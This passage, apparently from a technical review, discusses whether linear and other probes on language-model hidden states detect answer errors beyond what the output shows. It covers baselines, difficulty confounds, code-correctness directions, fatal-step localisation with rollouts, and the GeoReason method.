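| Logistic regression, test tasks included | 75 | 93 | 74 |
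| Difference of averages, test tasks left out | 71 | 74 | 68 |
| Difference of averages, test tasks included | 71 | 77 | 68 |

The accuracies of 66% to 74% on tasks left out of training must come from something those tasks share with the training data. The extra 21 points that logistic regression gained on summaries come from cues it did not learn from the other tasks. The probe built from averages gained much less, partly because adding eight datasets to 41 barely moves an average. A logistic regression trained on many tasks therefore seems to combine a modest general detector with several specific ones.

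The general part of the signal is probably real, but it may only indicate that a supplied answer doesn't fit. The transfer from sums to statements about cities and the transfer from MNLI verdicts to trivia verdicts both suggest more than a coincidence of format. Neither shows that a model's confident mistakes share a signal. Poulis and colleagues mention a proposal by Ying and others (2026) that models encode truth along a spectrum, from general directions to specific ones. That would explain why joint training helps and why training on the target task usually helps more. The same ordering appears on short answers in ProbeDrift.

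A more decisive experiment would train on many tasks and test on one that differs in subject, format and the source of its wrong answers, using only text the model wrote itself. Meanwhile, the hospital could train a probe on a varied collection that includes some of its own model's summaries, labelled by staff, and keep other summaries for testing. It could then retrain the probe without its own summaries. If accuracy on the test summaries fell to chance, the detector would have depended on cues specific to trial summaries, and the hospital would need new labels when it used the model for another kind of document.

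## Do hidden states add anything to what the output already shows?

Suppose the hospital trains a correctness probe on its own model's summaries and gets an AUROC of 0.70 on new ones. Some trials are complicated and have long summaries, and 40 of 100 long summaries contain an error, compared with 10 of 100 short ones. A detector that flags every long summary also has an AUROC of 0.70, and it needs no access to the model. Hidden states carry information about length, so the probe may only be detecting length.

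Format, topic and difficulty raise the same problem, since they also predict failure and a probe can read them from the hidden states. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a detector responds to errors themselves, or whether it gives the operator any information that the prompt and response don't. A probe that only recognises hard questions doesn't detect errors, but it could still be useful to the operator if no method that needs less compute recognises them equally well.

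### A perfect score from recognising the dataset

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state at the end of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But a probe could get a perfect score by recognising which dataset each question came from.

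Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from each hidden state whatever could be predicted linearly from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they conclude that the separation came entirely from format. The test can't establish that, because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset. Removing the effect of dataset also removes the effect of reasoning type, so accuracy would have dropped even if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning differently. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy isn't evidence for or against such a difference.

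Error detectors can use the same shortcut. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the deductive questions correctly, 93.6% of the inductive ones and 91.2% of the abductive ones. A detector that recognised only the dataset and ranked answers by its error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.69 on this model's mistakes. Researchers often train general detectors on pooled datasets with different error rates, which makes this shortcut easy to learn.

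The way a benchmark is built can also inflate scores. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that an artefact of teacher forcing, where a model processes a prepared answer instead of writing its own, raised AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used benchmarks. Once they controlled for it, most established detectors fell to near chance. Two supervised probes, one of them SAPLMA, still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, over 0.12 higher than a method that compares several sampled answers. On RAGTruth, however, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Rathmayr and colleagues' grounding probes did far better on RAGTruth after training on it, so results on a single benchmark can depend heavily on the protocol.

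### Measuring the gain

The incremental value of hidden states is the AUROC of a detector that uses them minus the AUROC of the best detector that doesn't:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

Here *H* is the hidden states and *S* is everything else the operator has, such as the prompt, the response and the token probabilities.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this gain for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In open-ended recall, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue identifier. This task tests whether the model invents identifiers, so a response counts as wrong if it contains one that doesn't exist, while a real but incorrect identifier counts as right. The other task is multiple-choice questions.

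They divided the information outside the hidden states into five blocks and trained a logistic regression on each. A second logistic regression combined the five scores into a baseline. To measure how much the hidden states add, they included a sixth score in the second regression, from a probe on the hidden states, and left the other five unchanged. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen.

| Information used | Recall | Multiple choice |
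|---|---|---|
| Answer: the identifiers, or the chosen letter | 0.983 | 0.488 |
| Surface form, such as length and format | 0.666 | 0.533 |
| Text of the response, or of the chosen option | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Prompt | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| All five combined | 0.989 | 0.820 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.944 | 0.829 |
| All five and hidden states | 0.991 | 0.849 |

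On their own, hidden states do well on both tasks, but they add little to the baseline. The next table shows the gains for both models. Its last column shows each gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the baseline's AUROC.

| Model and task | Baseline | With hidden states | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
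| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

All five gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The baseline in the last row includes Llama's full response, while the baseline in the row above includes only the text of the chosen option. Llama usually explains its choice, so adding the full response improved the baseline and cut the gain by about a third. Qwen usually writes just a letter, so the same change hardly affected its gain (0.0277).

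### Why the size of the gain depends on the baseline

A near-perfect baseline leaves little room for improvement. Out of 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right response, Qwen's recall baseline ranks 111 in the wrong order, and adding hidden states reduces this to 95. This is a gain of 0.0016, and the largest possible gain was 0.0111. As shares of the possible gain, the improvements on recall and multiple choice are much more similar. This share isn't a standard measure, and the last few misranked pairs may be the hardest to fix, but it is a reason not to treat the small gain on recall as evidence that the hidden states contain almost nothing new.

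The recall baseline was strong partly because the models repeated the same invented identifiers. Qwen's 693 wrong responses contained only 238 different ones, and the same identifier could appear in both the training and test data. A classifier could therefore memorize known inventions, which wouldn't help the hospital when its model invents a new journal article. When Li, Ma and Wang divided the identifiers into five groups and tested on each group in turn, Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285. This required redefining the labels and hidden states, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but this test is closer to the hospital's problem.

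A weak baseline, by contrast, inflates the gain from adding hidden states. Without token probabilities and repeated samples, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline falls to 0.568 and the gain grows to 0.257, about nine times larger. But the detector that includes hidden states also falls, from 0.849 to 0.825. A researcher who compared a probe only with features of the text could therefore report a larger gain while recommending a worse detector.

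Even the full baseline is slightly too weak on this task, because one of its five blocks, token probabilities and repeated samples, scores higher alone (0.826) than all five combined. The gain from hidden states is 0.023 when measured against that block, compared with 0.029 against the full baseline.

A better probe added little to what the output already showed. Li, Ma and Wang wrote a separate statement that each identifier exists in the catalogue and probed the hidden states for that statement. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the output alone was still only 0.0043. On multiple choice, a neural network with SAPLMA's architecture added 0.0045, and the confidence interval for that gain included zero.

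The baseline represented text as weighted counts of words and character sequences. A baseline that used another language model to read the same text might shrink the gain further. Li, Ma and Wang also trained and tested on the same task each time, so their results don't show how much hidden states would add on an unfamiliar task.

### Predicting success before the model answers

A probe that reads only the prompt predicts how likely the model is to succeed, so it has to be compared with other signs that a question is hard.

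Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested one such indicator, the length of the prompt. He gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming problems and predicted from the last prompt token whether its first solution would pass the tests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone scored 0.657. He then removed the linear effect of length from every coordinate of the hidden state:

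$$r_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, and *a_j* and *b_j* are the intercept and slope of a line fitted to coordinate *j* on the training problems. If a coordinate tends to rise by 0.01 per token, for example, the correction subtracts 2 more from that coordinate when the prompt is 200 tokens longer. A probe trained on what remained scored 0.842.

This procedure does not remove any non-linear relationship with length. However, three non-linear models that used only prompt length scored no higher than 0.657, so length doesn't seem to explain most of the probe's success. Topic and difficulty could still explain much of it. Di Cicco also limited each solution to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have partly learned which problems need long programs.

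*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with both question length and question wording, the latter measured by weighted word counts. The table gives AUROCs for some of the models tested. Success means a correct single answer in the first two rows, a correct majority vote over five answers for gpt-oss-20b, and at least one working program out of five for code.

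| Model and task | Probe | Word counts | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths, high reasoning effort | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

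The probe usually scores higher than the text features, but not always, and its 0.90 on code is only 0.06 better than counting words. These differences don't measure how much the probe adds to the text features, because two detectors may make different mistakes. In Li, Ma and Wang's multiple-choice test, Qwen's hidden states beat the baseline by only 0.009, but adding them to the baseline improved it by 0.029. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not report a detector that combines the probe with the text features.

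They also tested whether the probes only detect questions that people find hard, using about 4,000 competition maths problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes predicted those scores better (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64). But a probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's successes and failures predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did, at all three levels of reasoning effort, so the hidden states evidently contain information about what is hard for this particular model.

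That information became harder to extract as the model reasoned for longer. On the competition problems, the correlation with the success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The drop from 0.78 to 0.64 in the table is less certain, because it averages three datasets, one of which has only 30 problems, and gpt-oss-20b apparently failed just two of those at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes the signal less accessible to a linear probe. More of the outcome may also depend on what happens after the prompt, which no probe applied at the end of the prompt could detect.

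Predicting difficulty can be useful even when it doesn't detect errors. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of several models, and on one maths benchmark this matched the best model's accuracy of 92% at about 70% lower cost. The hospital could send difficult trials to a stronger model or to a person, but it would still need another way to check the summaries.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

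The most direct way to control for difficulty is to compare several answers to the same question. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues sampled five reasoning traces for each of 50 maths problems and looked at the problems with both right and wrong traces. The probe gave wrong traces a higher average score in all four models in their main comparison. The gaps ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69 under the bell-curve approximation used earlier for REMA.

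For Qwen2.5-3B, the estimate is 0.65, compared with 0.95 when the probe ranked traces from different problems. Much of the higher figure probably reflects how hard each problem is for the model. The estimate is rough because it rests on 18 problems, and problems that a model solves only some of the time may be unusually difficult for a probe. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong traces scored slightly lower than right ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

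Difficulty may also explain part of the paper's most striking comparison. After the first reasoning step, the probe on Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier using that step's word counts had 0.590. Yuan and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model represents an error that doesn't show in its text. But the hidden state also depends on the question, which the text classifier wasn't given. Word counts are also a crude summary of a text, and in one case covered in the next section, a text baseline nearly matches a confidence probe.

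If a probe mostly recognises hard problems, it should be poor at choosing among attempts at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues had two models attempt each problem 12 times and picked the trace with the lowest error score. That trace was right on 62% of problems for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B model, compared with 56% and 72% for a random trace and 75% for both models with a majority vote. At least one of the 12 traces was right on 88% of problems for the 3B model and 91% for the 7B model.

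Not every detector has this weakness. On one maths contest, CLUE's picks for Nemotron-1.5B were right much more often than random picks, so that model's hidden states must have contained some information about the particular attempt.

### Programs that differ only in the bug

Correct and incorrect programs for the same task can still differ in length, style and variable names. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove those differences. They began with pairs in which the correct program was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one was written by a language model. A direction fitted to such pairs could partly reflect who wrote the program.

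They therefore built new pairs by putting one small bug into each correct solution, such as changing a plus to a minus, and kept the altered programs that failed the tests. For each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found the direction from the average hidden state of incorrect programs to that of correct ones. They then used this direction to pick the correct program from four candidates. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

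| Test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from single-bug pairs, on new single-bug pairs | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Direction from single-bug pairs, choosing among four candidates | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Direction from ordinary pairs, choosing among four candidates | 56.7% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction that recognised planted bugs well was worse than guessing at judging whole programs. The choice of layer was part of the problem, since choosing it with BigCodeBench's own candidates instead of the planted bugs raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Adding versions of the buggy programs with different variable names and other harmless changes made almost no difference, so the direction doesn't seem to depend on these surface features.

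Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a correct program differs from judging a program written independently. A planted bug may stand out because it doesn't fit the surrounding code, whereas a model's own mistake may be part of a consistent program that solves the wrong problem. The same concern applies to probes trained on planted errors in arithmetic or on edited summaries.

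Ribeiro and colleagues also varied how they built the direction, and the best settings depended on the benchmark. With neutral prompts and ordinary pairs, averaging over the response gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, while using the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token was better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64%. The only consistent result was that subtracting the two averages generally worked better on both benchmarks than taking the direction in which the differences between paired programs varied most. Publishing only the best of many settings could make the signal look more robust than it is.

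### Does the model use the signal?

A probe shows that information is readable from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer. Yuan and colleagues call their error signal diagnostic, not causal, based on four attempts to improve the model's reasoning. In one, they chose among 12 traces. In another, they had the model try again when the probe flagged an error, which brought no improvement. These two attempts test whether the signal is useful for correction, but not whether it influences the reasoning, because neither changes the hidden states.

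The other two attempts did change them. In the first, Yuan and colleagues reduced the part of each hidden state that lies along the error direction *ŵ* while the model was writing:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Setting *α* to 1 removes that part completely, and larger values reverse it. Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across the two models.

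In the second, they blended in hidden states from a correct trace. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero and made its output incoherent. This is weak evidence about the error signal, because inserting hidden states from one text into another may disrupt everything the model is doing. In the same set of tests, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The published percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, in which case the model solved two more problems than before. The experiments therefore don't show whether the error signal plays a causal role.

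Random directions are a useful control for such experiments. When Sahoo and colleagues pushed hidden states from one kind of reasoning towards another, five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the intended one. But Cho and colleagues' correctness direction affected Qwen2-7B's error rate, while random directions had no significant effect. Whether a model uses the signal probably depends on the model, the task and the direction.

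For detection alone, a signal that can be read from the hidden states is enough, because the hospital can act on a warning even if the model can't use the signal. But a signal that only correlates with errors in the training data may stop doing so when the documents or the model change, so the hospital would have to keep checking it against new labelled summaries.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a general detector has to give the alternatives the same chance to succeed. At a minimum, it should include:

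- a baseline that combines the prompt, the full response, length, format, token probabilities and agreement among samples, trained on the same labelled examples as the detector;
- the AUROC of the baseline, of the hidden states and of the two together, with a confidence interval for the gain;
- right and wrong answers to the same questions, to control for difficulty;
- errors that the model made itself, with no systematic difference in source or format between right and wrong answers;
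- test data without the repeated answers or near-duplicates that would let a classifier memorise errors;
- a task left out of training for both the detector and the baseline;
- the share of errors caught at a false-alarm rate that the operator could accept.

The sixth requirement matters most for a detector meant to be general, and none of the experiments above on incremental value meets it. ProbeDrift comes closest with its hybrids of hidden states and output probabilities, but these rarely did better than sequence probability alone on short answers from unfamiliar datasets.

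## Does a general detector catch every kind of failure, and can it find the step that failed?

When a correctness probe flags one of the hospital's summaries, the model may be unable to summarise that trial at all, it might succeed on a second attempt, or it may have reasoned soundly until one bad step. Each case calls for a different response. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, tests whether a correctness probe catches all three kinds of failure equally well, and whether hidden states reveal the bad step.

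They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, 35,854 hard maths problems and sampled four traces from each model for nearly every problem. Of the 144,000 traces per model, 28,699 from Qwen3-4B and 24,871 from Qwen3-8B ended in a wrong answer.

### Three ways for a trace to fail

To sort the wrong traces, Subhnil and colleagues cut each one into steps of at least 400 tokens. They gave the model the problem and the trace up to a certain step, had it continue eight times, and counted how many of these continuations, or rollouts, reached the right answer. They did this at step 0 (the problem with no reasoning yet), at steps 1 and 2, and at every second step after that. They retested some steps with 16 rollouts.

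If *p̂_t* is the share of rollouts from step *t* that succeed, the best success rate at that step or any later one is

$$V_t^{*} = \max_{t' \geq t} \hat{p}_{t'}$$

A trace is recoverable at step *t* if this value is above 0.1. That gives three types of wrong trace:

- a capability gap is unrecoverable from step 0;
- a near miss is still recoverable at the last tested step, even though the trace ended in a wrong answer;
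- a single-step failure, which the paper calls a PIT, is recoverable at first and unrecoverable from some later step onwards.

In a single-step failure, the fatal step is the first tested step where *V\** is 0.1 or less. The table gives invented success rates for three ten-step traces.

| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
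| A | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capability gap |
| B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Single-step failure |
| C | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | Near miss |

The 0.06 in trace A is one success in 16 rollouts, which isn't enough to pass the threshold. In trace B, every rollout from step 4 fails, but a quarter of those from step 6 succeed, so the trace was still recoverable at step 4. *V\** is 0.63 up to step 2, 0.25 at steps 4 and 6, and 0 from step 8, which makes step 8 the fatal step, though the trace could have become unrecoverable at step 7, which has no rollouts. An earlier definition by Setlur and others picks the first step with the lowest success rate, which is step 4 in trace B. The two definitions agreed on only 15.4% of the single-step failures from the 4B model and 12.5% of those from the 8B model.

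The term "single-step failure" can be misleading because the best success rate was usually already low just before the fatal step. Only some traces went from a rate above 0.25 to unrecoverable in one tested step.

The term "capability gap" may also be too strong for what the rollouts measure. Each rollout could use up to 4,096 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for the original traces, so the model might have solved some of these problems with more tokens. Subhnil and colleagues acknowledge that the types depend on the token limits, the threshold and the number of rollouts.

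### Which failures the correctness probe misses

The correctness probe in this study is a small transformer that reads two middle-to-late layers at each step of a trace. Its AUROC on new problems was 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead is statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance.

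They counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. The shares in the table are calculated from their published counts.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 71.7% | 53% | 79.7% |
| Single-step failure | 39% | 71.4% | 38% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% | 49.0% | 9% | 46.6% |

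The miss rates are high partly because of the 50% cutoff. More than 80% of all traces were correct, so even a well-calibrated probe will often give a wrong trace a more than 50% chance of being correct. An operator could catch more failures by raising the cutoff to 80%, for example, but would also get more false alarms. Moving the cutoff wouldn't remove the difference between the types of failure, though. For the 8B model, the probe gave a randomly chosen single-step failure a higher score than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time.

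Much of this difference comes from other properties of the traces. When Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the value of *V\** at step 0, the gap in miss rates between single-step failures and near misses shrank from about 35 percentage points to 12.5 for the 8B model, and from about 22 to 3.7 for the 4B model. Only the adjusted gap for the 8B model exceeded eight points, which they had chosen beforehand as the smallest meaningful effect.

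A plausible explanation for what remains is that the probe detects a less settled state in a model that can still reach the right answer at the end of a trace. After a fatal step, the model's state may be more settled as it works towards a wrong answer. That would fit the earlier finding that an agent's internal states can be just as consistent when it is repeatedly wrong as when it is right.

### Why pooled labels allow uneven coverage

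Training with all errors in one class pushes a probe's output towards the probability that the answer is correct, given the hidden states. That target doesn't require the probe to treat different types of failure alike. Suppose the probe gives each of 1,000 traces an 80% chance of being correct, and 200 of them are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated on these traces whether the 200 include every type of failure or are all single-step failures.

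The probe catches near misses best even though they make up only 1% to 1.5% of all traces, so rarity doesn't explain the pattern either. A pooled detector learns whichever signs of failure are easiest to detect, and those may come from an uncommon type of failure.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states. Its target was still the final label for correct traces, but for wrong traces it was the success rate of the rollouts at each tested step. This probe reversed the ordering, giving a single-step failure a higher score than a near miss only 36% of the time for the 4B model and 40% for the 8B model, compared with 67% and 76% for the correctness probe.

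The rollout labels probably caused much of the reversal, because a near miss by definition has a success rate above 0.1 at its last tested step and a single-step failure does not. However, the two probes also differed in how they read the trace, how they weighted the steps and how long they trained. Their overall AUROCs differed by only about 0.03, so comparing those figures alone would not show that the probes rank these failures in opposite orders.

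The correctness probe missed capability gaps and single-step failures at almost the same rate, so Subhnil and colleagues built a classifier to tell the two apart. Its inputs are features from transcoders, the networks that CRV also uses to approximate parts of a layer. Its AUROC was 0.67 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model. The best method without internal signals scored 0.62 and 0.67, and the same classifier applied to ordinary hidden states scored 0.58 and 0.65. Even the transcoder classifier would often mistake one kind of failure for the other, which would lead to the wrong remedy.

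Choosing how to fix a failure may not require hidden states. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) separates failures due to unlucky sampling from failures that persist no matter how often the model retries. It uses three statistics computed from a problem's failed attempts, without reading their text. A rule based on these statistics raised the rescue rate by 12.2% on problems where retrying was not enough but a limited intervention could help. The method needs several failed attempts at each problem, so it suits an operator who already knows the answers are wrong.

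### Finding the fatal step

An operator who knew the fatal step could cut the trace just before it and let the model continue from there. Fatal steps tend to come late. The median one was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A detector could therefore do fairly well by always pointing to a late step, and Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that does just that. For a trace of *L* steps, the length rule predicts

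$$\hat{t} = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

where *f* is a fraction fitted on other problems. With *f* at 0.75, it predicts step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the fatal step.

The pointer probe takes the whole trace as input and learns to identify the fatal step directly. The value probe learns to predict the success rates, which determine the fatal step by definition.

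| Probe and model | Probe within two steps | Length rule within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B, 2,289 traces from new problems | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer probe, 4B, 818 traces from a separate set of rollouts | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value probe, 8B, about 2,850 traces per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe did not beat the length rule in any of 15 runs, and the value probe did worse than the rule in all of its runs. The average of five pointer probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one training setting and by 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0) under another. The probes therefore seem to capture a little information beyond the length of the trace, but too little for any single probe to beat the length rule.

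Distance from correct reasoning didn't reveal the fatal step either. On 76 traces from the 4B model, Subhnil and colleagues measured how far each step's hidden state lay from those of correct traces for the same problem. The AUROC for picking out the fatal step was near 0.5, or chance, at every layer they tested. Distance scored 0.55 or 0.56 at the layers their probes use, on 593 to 7,987 traces per comparison. A step's relative position in the trace did better, at 0.63 to 0.74. REMA's divergence point, discussed earlier, is a layer, not a step.

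The correctness probe's output falls at the fatal step, but mostly because of where that step lies in the trace. For the 8B model, the predicted chance of being correct was 3.5 percentage points lower at the fatal step than at the trace's other steps, and 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. The 4B model showed no clear difference in the second comparison.

A detector can also raise an alarm long before the step where the reasoning fails. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the probe for Qwen2.5-3B separated right from wrong traces most strongly at the first step, while for Qwen2.5-7B the separation grew over the trace. If the probe's score for a hard problem is high from the start, the first step that crosses the alarm threshold is weak evidence of where the reasoning failed.

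Detecting a fatal step while the model is still writing is also harder, because whether a step is fatal depends on what comes next. After step 4 of trace B, a monitor could at best detect that every rollout fails. It couldn't predict that the trace would become recoverable again at step 6. This doesn't explain the pointer probe's errors, because that probe reads the finished trace.

### What rollouts can find, and what they cost

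Rollouts locate the fatal step much better. Subhnil and colleagues replayed a search that checks some of the tested steps, then repeatedly halves the stretch where recovery could have been lost. On the 818 traces with a separate set of rollouts, the search came within two steps of the fatal step in 80.4% of cases, using success rates from an average of 6.6 steps per trace. But it uses the same rollouts that define the fatal step, so its score isn't comparable with a probe's. The result mainly shows that most of the rollouts are unnecessary once the search has narrowed down where to look.

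The idea of halving comes from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The search runs rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If none reaches the correct answer, the first error is probably in the first half. Otherwise, the search moves to the second half. With eight rollouts at each tested step, searching a 32-step solution takes about 40 rollouts, compared with 256 for testing every step. The search can go wrong when a trace recovers. On trace B, a search that tested step 4 early would place the error before that step.

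Rollouts still take a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports using about 23,040 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps with eight rollouts each, or roughly 83 GPU seconds per step. Rollouts also require a known correct answer to determine which ones succeeded. The hospital could therefore use them to build training data from trials with checked summaries, but not to check a new summary.

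### How far the negative result goes

A flaw in how Subhnil and colleagues stored the hidden states may have hurt their probes. The reading for each step should have come from the step's last token, but the stored positions did not account for padding (filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long). Some readings came from positions up to 512 tokens too early, which is more than the minimum length of a step. For about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. A probe that reads the right tokens might do better, but Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions.

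They think that noise in the rollout labels matters more. If a rollout from some step has a 20% chance of succeeding, all eight will fail about 17% of the time, and the step will look unrecoverable. The 4B model had two sets of rollouts. Of the 815 shared traces classed as single-step failures using one set, 84 were classed as a different type using the other. No predictor could match such labels perfectly, and the best achievable score is unknown.

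The noise may also favour the length rule. Suppose the true success rate is only 2% at each of the last ten tested steps of a trace. With eight rollouts per step, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 80 rollouts succeeds. A single success gives its step a measured rate of 0.125, which moves the fatal step past that step, however late it is in the trace. Retesting with 16 rollouts reduces this problem, because one success in 16 stays below the threshold. About 73% of the fatal steps in the main set had such a retest.

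Errors in the final labels seem less important, because correcting the mislabelled answers only lowered the 8B model's miss rate for single-step failures from 81.5% to 80.0%. But all the results come from one model family and one subject, and a mathematical derivation may fail in different ways from a trial summary.

### GeoReason and the first wrong step

Alvarez and Baheri (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*. They look for the first step that is wrong in itself. Their method, GeoReason, assumes that correct reasoning moves smoothly through the hidden states and that the first error causes a sudden jump. It combines a teacher that uses labels for every step with a student that learns to work without them.

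The teacher mean-pools the hidden states of each step into a vector *h_t*. It then measures each step relative to the correct steps of the same trace:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \frac{h_t - \bar{h}_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here *h̄*₀ is the average of the trace's correct steps and *σ*₀ is their spread. Next, the teacher looks for directions in which first errors stand out. It computes the matrix

$$M = (\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top} + C_1 - C_0$$

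from the means *μ* and covariances *C* of the rescaled steps, where 0 marks correct steps and 1 marks errors. The 16 leading directions of *M* are those where errors lie far from correct steps or vary a lot, and where correct steps vary little. Within these directions, the teacher measures how far each step lies from the correct ones, how far the trace has just moved and how abruptly it has turned. A small neural network converts these measurements into a probability of error.

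The teacher can't serve as a detector because computing *h̄*₀ requires labels showing which steps are correct, even on test data. Alvarez and Baheri say so and treat the teacher as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. That bound may be too high, because the teacher could score a wrong step as unusual even if errors left no trace in the hidden states. If four correct steps vary independently, each with a total variance of 1, their average squared distance from their own mean is 0.75. For a fifth step drawn from the same distribution, the average squared distance from that mean is 1.25, simply because the fifth step wasn't used to compute the mean.

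The student is a recurrent network that reads the raw hidden states of a whole trace in both directions. It is trained on the step labels and the teacher's probabilities, and needs no labels after training. It reports the first step whose score crosses a threshold. Alvarez and Baheri tested it on ProcessBench and PRM800K, two collections of maths solutions with labelled steps, and on HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The table gives its accuracy at finding the first error, with token entropy for comparison.

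| Dataset | Student, familiar data | Student, dataset left out of training | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 34.4% | 38.7% | 46.3% |
| PRM800K | 92.9% | 9.7% | 43.8% |
| HaluEval | 78.6% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% | 50.4% | 68.5% |

On familiar data, the student does very well on PRM800K and TruthfulQA but does worse than entropy on ProcessBench. According to the paper's abstract, however, both teacher and student outperform such baselines on familiar data. That claim holds for AUROC, where the student scored 0.75 on ProcessBench and entropy scored 0.57.

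Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if it can't find the first error. In a ten-step trace with the first error at step 6, using the step number as the score would rank every wrong step above every correct one. They don't compare the student with a rule based on position or length, though such a rule was the hardest to beat at finding fatal steps.

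The student's AUROC on a dataset fell to between 0.51 and 0.63 when that dataset was left out of training. On PRM800K, accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 9.7%, which suggests that the student had relied on something specific to that dataset. The student also failed when it was trained on one language model and applied to another, with AUROCs of 0.33 to 0.59, compared with about 0.94 on the same model. This is less surprising, because there is no reason for a given coordinate of a hidden state to mean the same thing in Qwen as in Llama. The hospital could avoid this second problem by training the student on its own model, but it would need step labels for its own kind of document.

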